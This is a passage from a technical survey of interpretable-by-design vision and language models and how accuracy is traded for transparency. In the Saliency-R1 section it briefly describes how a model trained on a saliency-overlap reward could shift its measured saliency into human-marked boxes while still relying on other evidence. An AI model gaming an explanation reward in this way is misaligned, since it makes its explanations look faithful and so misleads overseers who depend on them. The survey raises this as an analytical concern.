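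The converted networks had extra training that the originals did not, so their gains in accuracy may not come from the B-cos layers. The largest drop in accuracy, from 80.9% to 77.3%, was for a ResNet-50 whose original training was unusually long and varied. Arya and colleagues may have lost some of the benefit of that training when they fine-tuned the network with their simpler recipe.

The conversion worked less well on recent vision transformers, which are trained on billions of images, often without class labels. *Align Once to Explain* (Maser, Gairola and colleagues, CVPR 2026) therefore converts them without labels. Its method, ALOE, copies the original network, gives the copy B-cos layers with B = 2, and trains the copy to reproduce the original's features on 15 million photographs. The loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two networks' feature vectors, so only the vectors'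 directions have to match.

The training compares the final features of each photograph and the features of every patch at one third, two thirds and the full depth of the network. In a test with one model, matching only the final features gave an average accuracy of 75.5% across ten datasets, and adding the patch features at the three depths raised it to 85.4%.

To measure ImageNet accuracy, the researchers froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features. The supplement to *Align Once to Explain* gives these results:

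| Original network | Accuracy, original to converted | Change | Grid Pointing Game, original to converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, base | 84.20% to 83.80% | −0.40 | 54.4% to 81.0% |
| SigLIP2, large | 87.20% to 87.08% | −0.12 | 48.0% to 78.2% |
| SigLIP2, so400m | 87.89% to 87.76% | −0.13 | 48.8% to 77.8% |
| SigLIP2, so400m, high resolution | 88.62% to 88.36% | −0.26 | 49.0% to 79.2% |
| DINOv3, small | 78.64% to 77.72% | −0.92 | 52.9% to 79.6% |
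| DINOv3, base | 84.36% to 84.04% | −0.32 | 62.0% to 82.7% |
| DINOv3, large | 86.92% to 86.64% | −0.28 | 64.7% to 80.7% |
| ViT trained with labels, base | 81.16% to 81.12% | −0.04 | 55.8% to 82.5% |

For the SigLIP2 and DINOv3 models, accuracy falls by 0.12 to 0.92 points and the grid score rises by 16 to 30 points. A saliency map spread evenly over the grid would score 25%.

The main text gives slightly different figures for the base SigLIP2 model, with accuracy falling from 84.24% to 83.67% and a grid score of 84.2% for the converted network. Both sets compare the same two models, so the accuracy loss is either 0.4 or 0.6 points. The high-resolution pair is a less certain match, because the supplement lists 384-pixel images for the original network and 432-pixel ones for the converted network. The figures for the older conversion method vary much more. For the network trained with labels,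 ALOE leads that method by 9.2 points in the main text and 3.5 in the supplement.

Performance also fell more on some other tasks than on ImageNet. The base SigLIP2 model's accuracy at classifying types of aircraft fell by 5.4 points according to the main text, but by 2.4 according to the supplement. The base DINOv3 model's typical error in estimating the distance to each part of a scene rose by more than 20%.

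The gains in the grid scores reflect changes in both the network and the explanation method, because the original networks' maps come from AttnLRP, the relevance method for transformers, while the converted networks' maps come from W(x)x. On the base DINOv3 model, the researchers also applied the same post-hoc methods to both networks. Integrated gradients and two methods that use attention scored substantially higher on the converted network, but AttnLRP did not. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the converted network, whose evidence for a class seems to be more concentrated on the object.

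The evidence about faithfulness is more mixed. When the researchers removed the highest-ranked blocks of a picture, the converted networks' confidence fell faster than that of the original networks with blocks ranked by AttnLRP or integrated gradients. With SigLIP2, however, the original network's confidence fell even faster when LIME ranked the blocks. These tests also compare different networks, and missing blocks may simply disturb a converted network more.

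In a study of plausibility, 41 online workers chose between pairs of maps for the base DINOv3 model. The researchers estimated that people would prefer a B-cos map to an integrated gradients map 63.5% of the time, and to a LIME map 85.3% of the time. LIME, the method people liked least, had done best in the removal test on SigLIP2.

Some B-cos maps spread widely over the background. The supplement suggests that the network may really have used the background in those pictures, which is the right way to treat an unattractive map when its contributions sum exactly to the network's output. But if someone keeps using the original network and explains it with maps from its B-cos copy, the explanation is post hoc again, and it comes from a network that only approximates the original.

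### B-cos language models

Wang and colleagues converted BERT and two similar models while fine-tuning them to classify text, with B = 1.5. They report that accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point on both AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic, and HateXplain, but their more detailed results for HateXplain imply a loss of 2.1 points. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, accuracy fell by 4.21 points, from 94.06% to 89.85%.

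The table compares the comprehensiveness of B-cos maps with that of the best post-hoc method on each dataset. A higher score is better.

| Dataset | Best post-hoc map of ordinary BERT | Best post-hoc map of B-cos BERT | B-cos map of B-cos BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 52.2 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| IMDB | 58.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 |
| HateXplain | 44.9 | 44.9 | 59.7 |

B-cos maps score an average of 14.6 points higher on comprehensiveness than the best post-hoc maps of ordinary BERT. But comprehensiveness also depends on the model, so it is fairer to compare B-cos maps with post-hoc maps of the same B-cos BERT. In that comparison, B-cos maps lead by 5 to 6 points on two datasets and 15 on the third.

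The test with joined passages gives a less consistent result. On IMDB, sampled Shapley values for ordinary BERT put 71.3% of the positive saliency on the correct passage, compared with 70.3% for B-cos maps. On the other two datasets, B-cos maps did better than any post-hoc method.

More training can recover some of the lost accuracy. Wang and colleagues gave a converted model 20 passes of general training on Wikipedia before fine-tuning it on IMDB, which raised its accuracy to 91.75% and the share of saliency on the right passage to 76.7%. This took about ten times as many training steps as converting and fine-tuning together.

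The trained model produced maps for 100 film reviews in 0.08 seconds, whereas explaining them on ordinary BERT took 6.8 seconds with LIME and 37 seconds with sampled Shapley values. All of these models are small classifiers that choose between a few labels. Wang and colleagues did not test a model that writes text, so the losses in accuracy could be quite different for one that chooses among 100,000 tokens.

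### Training a network to resist small changes

In *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the speckle in plain gradient maps by making CLIP's image network smoother. For each training picture, their method finds tiny pixel changes that move the network's features as far as possible from their original values, then adjusts the network to keep the features near those values despite the changes. The training needs no captions and took two passes through ImageNet.

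Gong and colleagues prove that this is approximately the same as penalising large gradients. For example, if a linear function has gradients of 2 and −1 for two pixels, and each pixel can change by at most 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. To lower this maximum, training has to reduce the sum of the gradients' absolute values. Penalising this sum tends to push many small gradients to zero, so the map highlights fewer pixels.

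The limit on the changes works as another dial. The table shows accuracy for a large CLIP model that classifies pictures by matching them to class names, with limits given as shares of the full range of brightness:

| Largest change to a pixel | ImageNet | Average of 13 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74.9% | 73.0% |
| 1/255 | 75.9% | 70.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 67.1% |
| 4/255 | 70.9% | 61.0% |

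The model's performance suffers least on ImageNet, presumably because the fine-tuning used ImageNet pictures. On satellite photographs, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 31.6% at the weakest setting. Testing only on ImageNet would have shown an improvement.

Gong and colleagues tested the maps mainly on a smaller CLIP model with the 4/255 limit. The brightest pixel of a plain gradient map fell on the object in 25.8% of pictures before fine-tuning and 71.2% after. For Grad-CAM, the figures were 51.0% and 74.0%. But the figure for Grad-ECLIP, a method designed for CLIP, rose only from 86.6% to 87.4%, so someone who already uses a good post-hoc method gains little in return for the lost accuracy.

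This training could make gradient maps more faithful as well as clearer, because a smoother network's gradient stays accurate for larger changes to the input. Gong and colleagues did not measure faithfulness directly. They used the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR), and accuracy fell faster with the new maps. But ROAR tests newly trained networks rather than the original one, so this result is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

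The fine-tuned model is also more resistant to attack. Deliberate changes of up to 2/255 per pixel reduced the original model's average accuracy on the 13 datasets to zero, while the model trained with that limit kept 44%. For some users, this resistance may justify the loss of accuracy better than the clearer maps do.

### Extra prediction heads

*Multi-Head Explainer* (Sun and Liò, 2025) adds small modules between the blocks of an existing network. Each module has a gate that strengthens or weakens the block's feature maps and an extra head that predicts the class from them. The head's weights show how strongly each feature map supports each class. As in class activation mapping, a weighted sum of the feature maps gives a heat map. The method combines heat maps from several depths to add detail.

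| Task | Standard model | With the modules |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.75% | 70.57% |
| PathMNIST (tissue from the bowel) | 90.90% | 95.18% |
| OrganAMNIST (organs in scans) | 95.10% | 97.66% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 96.30% | 96.66% |
| TissueMNIST (kidney cells) | 68.10% | 66.81% |
| AG News | 94.56% | 93.63% |

Differences in training could explain the apparent gains in accuracy and transparency in the image results, because Sun and Liò took the standard models' figures from published reports instead of training those models themselves. The comparison on AG News is fairer because they ran both models, and there the modules lowered accuracy by about 0.9 points.

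The new maps did better in the removal tests on only some datasets. Hiding the areas they highlighted lowered confidence by 43% on PathMNIST, compared with 15% for Grad-CAM. On BloodMNIST, Grad-CAM produced the larger drop (78% against 72%). On AG News, removing the words SHAP highlighted lowered confidence by 27%, compared with 12% for the new method.

Sun and Liò also propose a score that multiplies the fall in confidence by a factor for the size of the highlighted area. The factor is 1 for a map that covers a quarter of the picture, but only about 0.14 for one that covers 60%. Their method gets the highest score on both medical datasets. However, the factor would penalize a faithful map of a network that uses the whole picture, because that map would have to be large.

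Another problem with the extra heads is that the trained network predicts the class from its final layer alone. A heat map from an early head shows what that head would have used for its own prediction, which may differ from what the final layer uses. Users can also filter out features that count against a class, which makes the map cleaner but less complete.

### Rewarding overlap with human-marked regions

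*Saliency-R1*, released in April 2026, makes the saliency map part of the training goal. The method trains Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures after writing out its reasoning. The map follows attention from the image patches to the words of the reasoning, and from those words to the answer. To save time, it counts only each patch's direct contribution to a word's score, not indirect contributions through other positions.

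The training data include 8,080 questions with a box around the part of the picture that a person would need to answer them. Each answer earns a reward:

reward = correct answer (0 or 1) + correct format (0 or 1) + share of saliency inside the box

A correct, well-formatted answer with 60% of its saliency inside the box gets a reward of 2.6. The same answer with 30% inside gets 2.3, and a wrong answer with 90% inside gets 1.9. The training program samples eight answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

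The model first learned from about 273,000 examples of written reasoning. These are the results for the version with 7 billion parameters:

| Stage of training | Average accuracy on nine benchmarks | Saliency inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 19.3% |
| After the reasoning examples | 66.0% | 23.7% |
| With rewards for answer and format only | about 67.1% | 25.3% |
| With all three rewards | 68.6% | 30.1% |

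The saliency reward accounts for about 1.5 of the 3.5 points of extra accuracy and for slightly less than half of the extra saliency inside the box. Accuracy rose on eight of the nine benchmarks and fell from 82.8% to 81.8% on the other. The 3-billion-parameter version improved from 60.6% to 64.9% on average.

Overlap between a saliency map and a human-marked box measures plausibility. A model can increase this overlap by starting to use the marked region, or by shifting its measured saliency into the box while still using other evidence. The second is possible because attention can carry evidence from outside the box into patches inside it. The map also leaves out indirect routes, so the reward does not discourage a model from using them.

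*Saliency-R1* includes deletion and insertion tests, and its maps did well in them. With the top 15% of pixels removed from a set of everyday photographs, the answer's rescaled likelihood was 59.5%, compared with 64.2% for AttnLRP (lower is better). But the tests used the smaller model before any training on the saliency reward, so they support the method of computing maps on an ordinary model. The maps may not stay faithful after that training.

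A version trained with only the saliency reward provides the best evidence that the training changes more than the map. Its average accuracy was 0.6 points below that of the full version and higher than that of the version rewarded for correct answers and format. Changing the measured saliency without changing what the model uses would be unlikely to have produced this improvement. The evidence is still indirect, because better answers do not show that each map is correct.

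B-cos networks are less exposed to this problem because their training does not reward saliency in particular places, and their scores add up to the output whatever the map looks like. A direct test for a network trained on human-marked boxes would be to reward saliency on the bird in the Waterbirds pictures. If the network then relied on the bird, its accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds should rise well above the standard network's 60%. If accuracy stayed near 60% while the maps highlighted the bird, the reward would have made the maps more plausible and less faithful.

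## How researchers choose a balance point

Designers can usually build an interpretable layer in many versions, from a handful of concepts to thousands, and each version has its own accuracy. To settle on one, researchers mostly follow these steps:

1. Train an unconstrained comparison model with the same data and computing power.
2. Choose a measure of transparency, such as the number of concepts behind a prediction.
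3. Train a series of models that differ in one setting, or dial.
4. Plot accuracy against transparency and drop every model for which another is better on one aim and no worse on the other. The models that remain form the Pareto frontier.
5. Use a rule to select one model from the frontier.

### The comparison model and the dial

Stammer and colleagues compare each bottleneck only with an opaque classifier on the same backbone. Methods built on different backbones can differ in raw accuracy simply because one backbone suits the task better.

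Researchers can adjust the balance between accuracy and transparency by changing the weight of a loss term, the number of concepts, the sparsity of a layer or, in B-cos networks, the exponent B. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, used sparsity. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 weights for each ImageNet class, far too many to read. The researchers trained a replacement layer with a penalty on the size of the weights, which sets many to exactly zero. They repeated this with different penalty strengths to produce layers ranging from one with no nonzero weights to a fully dense one. The rest of the network stays frozen, so training the whole series takes only hours on a single graphics processor. A layer with 20 to 30 features per class reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for the full layer.

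Debot and Marra instead varied the weight of their penalty on side-channel use. Increasing this weight from zero can make a network more transparent with almost no loss of accuracy. For example, one of their networks predicts from a celebrity's photograph whether the person is young. With the penalty, its best accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%, while the largest weights in the label layer moved from unnamed units to concepts such as "gray hair".

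The balance point can vary from picture to picture. Stammer and colleagues train their label layer on varying numbers of concepts, always added in the same order, so that it works with any number of them. When classifying a picture, the model can then add concepts one at a time until its confidence passes a threshold. It passed 90% with two concepts for a photograph of a gorilla, but needed 14 to reach 95% for a photograph of a polar bear. The threshold only controls confidence, so a prediction from two concepts can still be wrong.

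### Concepts per decision

The total number of concepts is a crude measure of transparency, because a model may have thousands of concepts but use only a few for each answer. In *VLG-CBM* (2024), Srivastava, Yan and Weng proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC):

NEC = nonzero weights in the label layer / number of classes

A label layer with 200 classes and 1,000 nonzero weights has an NEC of 5. Comparing bottlenecks at the same NEC also limits leakage, because the accuracy a dense label layer can reach with random concepts drops quickly as the NEC falls.

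De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, point out a drawback. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. But a pineapple may be peeled or still in the field, so a class can need many concepts even if each picture needs only a few. Their alternative, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), looks at each decision separately. It ranks the concepts by their contributions to a class score, and the NCC is the average, over pictures and classes, of the smallest k for which:

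sum of the k largest contributions ≥ τ × sum of all contributions

The sums use absolute values, and De Santis and colleagues set τ to 0.95. Suppose the contributions to a class have absolute values of 4, 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 10. The three largest add up to only 9, so a fourth is needed to reach 95% of the total, or 9.5. The count is therefore 4, while the NEC would be 5.

The choice between the two measures affects accuracy. In a seven-class skin lesion classifier, an NEC of 5 left 29 concepts in use and gave 69.4% accuracy, while an NCC of 5 left 47 and gave 72.8%.

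### Three selection rules

Suppose an unconstrained bird classifier has 81% accuracy, and its designers have also trained models with bottlenecks of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 concepts. A(n) is the accuracy of the model with n concepts.

An accuracy tolerance t selects the model with the fewest concepts that satisfies:

A(n) ≥ A(unconstrained) − t

A weighted sum charges a penalty p for each concept and selects the model with the highest value of:

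A(n) − p × n

The knee is the point where the curve bends most sharply and further concepts stop adding much. One common way to find it rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1 and selects the model that is highest above the straight line between the two ends:

height = (A(n) − lowest A) / (highest A − lowest A) − (n − lowest n) / (highest n − lowest n)

| Concepts | Accuracy | Points below 81% | Value at p = 0.05 | Value at p = 0.5 | Height above the line |
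|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.0% | 11.0 | 69.75 | 67.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 76.0% | 5.0 | 75.5 | 71.0 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 79.0% | 2.0 | 78.0 | 69.0 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 80.0% | 1.0 | 77.5 | 55.0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 80.3% | 0.7 | 75.3 | 30.3 | 0 |

Researchers who accept a loss of up to 2 points of accuracy would choose 20 concepts, and those who accept up to 5 points would choose 10. With a penalty of 0.05 points per concept they would choose 20, and with a penalty of 0.5 points they would choose 10. The knee of the accuracy curve is also at 20 concepts.

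Tolerances can be ambiguous. If "within 5%" means 5% of 81 rather than 5 percentage points, the limit is 76.95%, and the rule selects 20 concepts instead of 10. Jethani and colleagues used the rule to choose how many pixels an explanation should contain, taking the most interpretable setting with an accuracy "within 5%" of a model given the whole image. On chest X-rays the full model scored 78.0% and the selected settings scored as low as 73.0%, so they evidently meant percentage points. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer within 5% of the best accuracy on validation pictures, which are set aside for such choices. On a set of ten kinds of scene, the accuracy they report for that layer is 5.9 points lower (77.4% against 83.3%), presumably because they measured it on different pictures.

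The penalty in a weighted sum sets how much accuracy each additional concept must add to justify including it. Going from 10 to 20 concepts adds 0.3 points per concept, and going from 20 to 50 adds only 0.033, so any penalty between those two values selects 20. The result is therefore fairly stable when the penalty changes, but few people could say how much accuracy they would trade for one fewer concept.

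A weighted sum can also miss part of the frontier. Suppose the 10-concept model had 72% accuracy instead of 76%. It would still be on the frontier, because no model with 10 concepts or fewer is more accurate. But its weighted sum beats the 5-concept model's only if the penalty is below 0.4, and the 20-concept model's only if the penalty is above 0.7, so no penalty can select it. On the plot, it lies below the straight line between its neighbours. A tolerance of 9 points would select it.

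Training with a weighted loss has the same limitation, so a sweep of loss weights may jump from one end of a frontier to the other. Debot and Marra saw such a jump in networks with simple label layers trained to add two handwritten digits. The networks were either very accurate and completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. Debot and Marra attribute this to the label layers being too simple to compute the sum. They are probably right, but a gap in the sweep doesn't by itself prove that no intermediate model exists.

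Designers can find the knee without setting a tolerance or penalty, but its position depends on which models they happened to train. If they add a model with 1,000 concepts and 80.5% accuracy, the knee moves from 20 concepts to 50.

### Differences too small to measure

With 1,000 test pictures, an accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.025

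The models with 20, 50 and 100 concepts differ by at most 1.3 points, so their order may be due to chance. The 20-concept model is exactly at the 2-point limit, and a different set of test images could easily put it outside that limit.

Testing two models on the same pictures gives a more precise comparison, because only the pictures that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the 50-concept model alone is right on 30 pictures and the 20-concept model alone is right on 20. The difference is 1 point, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so even this comparison doesn't show which is better. Measuring a single model's accuracy with a margin of half a point would take about 24,600 pictures.

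Choosing a model also introduces error, because the one that looks best on one set of pictures was probably a little lucky there. Stammer and colleagues stop adding concepts when the bottleneck comes close enough to its opaque teacher on validation pictures. For ten breeds of dog, the bottleneck slightly beat the teacher on those pictures but was 1.8 points worse on the test pictures.

The tolerance worked roughly as intended on some datasets. For 15 kinds of machine, raising it from 0 to 0.2 points cut the average number of concepts from 143 to 89, and the bottleneck fell from 0.3 points above the teacher to 0.6 below. For skin lesions, the same change widened the gap from 3.1 to 8.8 points on the validation pictures but only from 2.2 to 2.5 on the test pictures. Stammer and colleagues blame this on a weak teacher and a small, unbalanced validation set, and advise against tuning the tolerance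 too aggressively.

### Rankings that depend on the measure

The ranking of two models by transparency can change with the measure used. Panousis and Marcos trained two bird classifiers on the same CLIP backbone with nearly equal accuracy, 69.7% and 71.2%. The first activates about 14 of the 312 concepts for each photograph and the second about 23, so the first is more transparent when measured by sparsity. But only 20% of the first model's active concepts match the human annotations, compared with 44% of the second's.

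Debot and Marra separate two further meanings of transparency that can conflict: whether a person can follow the step from the concepts to the answer, and whether the answer depends only on things a person can read. A network might have a linear label layer and one unnamed unit that already contains the answer. Anyone could follow the arithmetic, but the named concepts would play no part in the answer. Another network might predict from named concepts alone but combine them in an opaque way, so a reader would know which concepts were used but not how they led to the answer.

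The order can even change with the number of concepts at which researchers make the comparison. De Santis and colleagues tested several designs at an NCC of 5 and also averaged their accuracy over six settings from 5 to 30:

| Design | Birds, NCC of 5 | Birds, average | ImageNet, NCC of 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free design of Oikarinen and colleagues | 58.1% | 71.1% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
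| DN-CBM (concepts from CLIP's features) | 48.1% | 66.2% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| De Santis and colleagues' design | 73.7% | 74.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| Unconstrained network | 76.7% | 76.7% | 76.2% | 76.2% |

On ImageNet, the label-free design is more accurate than DN-CBM when each decision uses five concepts, but less accurate on average. DN-CBM uses a different backbone from the other designs, so the accuracy gap between it and the unconstrained network does not cleanly measure how much accuracy its design loses.

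Using few concepts per decision doesn't guarantee that the concepts mean anything. One version of the *VLG-CBM* method labels each concept only on pictures of the classes it belongs to. De Santis and colleagues replaced its concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", and it still came close to the unconstrained network's accuracy with only one or two concepts per decision. This can happen because a concept marked in training as present only in pictures of one class is nearly equivalent to a label for that class. In their own design, real concepts beat random ones at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two performed about equally well from about 10 upwards. Random concepts can therefore help set an upper limit on the NCC, since once they match real concepts, the extra accuracy no longer depends on what the names mean.

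A rule that picks the fewest input features within an accuracy tolerance can favor explanations that encode the answer. Under Jethani and colleagues' tolerance, L2X explained each handwritten digit with a single pixel, because accuracy was only 1.8 points below the full model's. This was the most interpretable setting by the chosen measure, but the pixel's position was a code for the digit.

Concept accuracy can also mislead, because it can be high even when a network misses most of the concepts that are present. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán therefore recommend reporting each concept's recall (the share of true cases the network finds) instead of one accuracy pooled over all concepts.

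Panousis and Marcos prefer a combined score, their Clarity metric, to a Pareto frontier, because a model with excellent accuracy and sparsity can look good on a frontier even if all its concepts are wrong. That objection is fair when the plot leaves out precision, but a plot that includes it shows the failure, and a designer can then require a minimum precision. A combined score also weights the aims the same way for everyone, though a doctor and a shopkeeper may want different weights.

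### Moving the whole frontier

Adjusting a model's settings can trade accuracy for transparency, but better components can improve one without sacrificing the other. When Panousis and Marcos gave one of their bird classifiers a larger CLIP backbone, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 77.5% with almost no change in sparsity or precision. Gao and colleagues found that their larger weight-sparse language models did better on both accuracy and transparency.

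Using a larger backbone doesn't necessarily narrow the accuracy gap between an interpretable model and an unconstrained one, because it usually improves both. When a large interpretable model matches a small opaque one, the extra computing power has made up for the lost accuracy.

Better concepts can also improve the trade-off without a larger backbone. De Santis and colleagues extract patterns that the unconstrained network has already learned, use the language model GPT-4.1 to name them and label about 1,000 pictures for each, and then train a new concept layer on those labels. With the same ResNet-18 backbone and an NCC of 5, this design beat the label-free one by 15.6 points on birds. Labelling pictures for ImageNet's 2,648 concepts cost about $370. Sending one picture per request instead of 25 would have made the labels more accurate, but De Santis and colleagues estimate that it would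 have cost $9,250.

### Whether the transparency helps anyone

A point on a frontier does not measure whether people benefit from the transparency. Wong and colleagues tested whether a sparse layer helps people anticipate a network's behaviour. They showed online workers five features that a layer uses for one class, without naming the class, and asked which of three pictures the network would match best to that class. Workers were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the full one, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

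The sparse layers also helped Wong and colleagues find a fault in a classifier of toxic comments. Developers had retrained it to stop treating words for religions and other identities as signs of toxicity, but it now treated those words as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to one insult lowered its toxicity score from 0.52 to 0.49, which changed the label to non-toxic.

Researchers can separately test whether a model helps people make decisions. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) did this with 705 people recruited online in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the second, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items and received no feedback. The bottleneck had six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped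 chest" for sparrows, and gave the right answer for eight of the ten items.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of support. The percentages are the share of correct judgements:

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

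For emails, all three kinds of support beat no support, with no significant differences among them. When the model was wrong, though, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.047). For sparrows, only the two kinds of concept support were significantly better than no support, but neither was significantly better than the answer alone.

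People mostly used the controls as intended. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. They were also right more often on sparrows where they had changed a concept (88% against 79%). With emails, changing concepts made no difference, perhaps because it is less obvious whether an email conveys "time pressure" than whether a chest has stripes.

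About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues left them out of the sparrow results, the group's accuracy rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). Their conclusion that interactive concepts can beat opaque support rests largely on this comparison. It is weak evidence because the people who remained may have been more careful, while the answer-only group still included its less engaged members. They argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since leaving out the same kind of people did not improve accuracy on the email task. But carefulness may matter more in an unfamiliar task like the sparrow one.

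Concepts did not increase trust in the model. Among people who changed concepts, agreement that the model could outperform a novice was slightly lower than among those who saw only its answer. That could be a healthy reaction to seeing the model's mistakes.

The study also doesn't measure the effect of choosing a less accurate model for its transparency, because every supported group saw answers from a model that was right 80% of the time. The effect can be roughly estimated from the results. People who saw only the answer were right on 85% of the sparrows when the model was right, and their overall 79% implies about 55% when it was wrong. Each extra point of model accuracy would therefore raise their own accuracy by about 0.3 points. If an opaque model were 5 points more accurate than the bottleneck, and people relied on it to the same extent, their accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points.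 People who could change the concepts scored 4 points higher than those who saw only the answer, which is more than the 1.5 points, but the study can't rule out that this gain is due to chance.

### How much accuracy a use can spare

Researchers often apply the same tolerance to very different uses. Jethani and colleagues allowed a loss of 5 points for both handwritten digits and chest X-rays, and Wong and colleagues allowed 5% for both photographs and toxic comments, although they note that the limit can vary with the application. For the X-rays, a loss of 5 points raises the number of errors per 100 by about a quarter, from 22 to 27, but for the digits it more than triples them, from 2.2 to 7.2. A limit on the percentage increase in errors would be easier to compare between uses.

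In medicine, the kind of error also matters. On skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues' design with an NCC of 5 lost 6.6 points of accuracy but 5.2 points of balanced accuracy, which gives a rare cancer as much weight as a common mole. A doctor may also recover some of the loss. In one case, the model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and predicted a basal cell carcinoma, and setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. A bottleneck that makes three more errors per 100 patients is still worth using if doctors who read the concepts catch more than three extra errors. They are unlikely to do this if they must check hundreds of concepts. Stammer and colleagues' bottleneck for skin lesions has 447, while Bogani and colleagues limited theirs to six to keep the task manageable.

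High stakes make both errors and unexplained decisions more serious, so they don't automatically justify a larger loss of accuracy. Even Rudin's proposed rule for certain high-stakes decisions doesn't require sacrificing accuracy.

An online shop might use a neural network to match products to searches. A wrong result wastes only a few seconds of a customer's time, so the shop could accept some loss of accuracy, but it would gain little in return because customers don't inspect or correct concept scores. Transparency would help the developers, who might want to know why the search keeps favouring one brand. They could train a sparse last layer like Wong and colleagues' for their own use and leave the original network in service. Customers would then lose no accuracy, but the sparse layer would be a post-hoc explanation of the original network, and the developers would have to test whether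 it is faithful.
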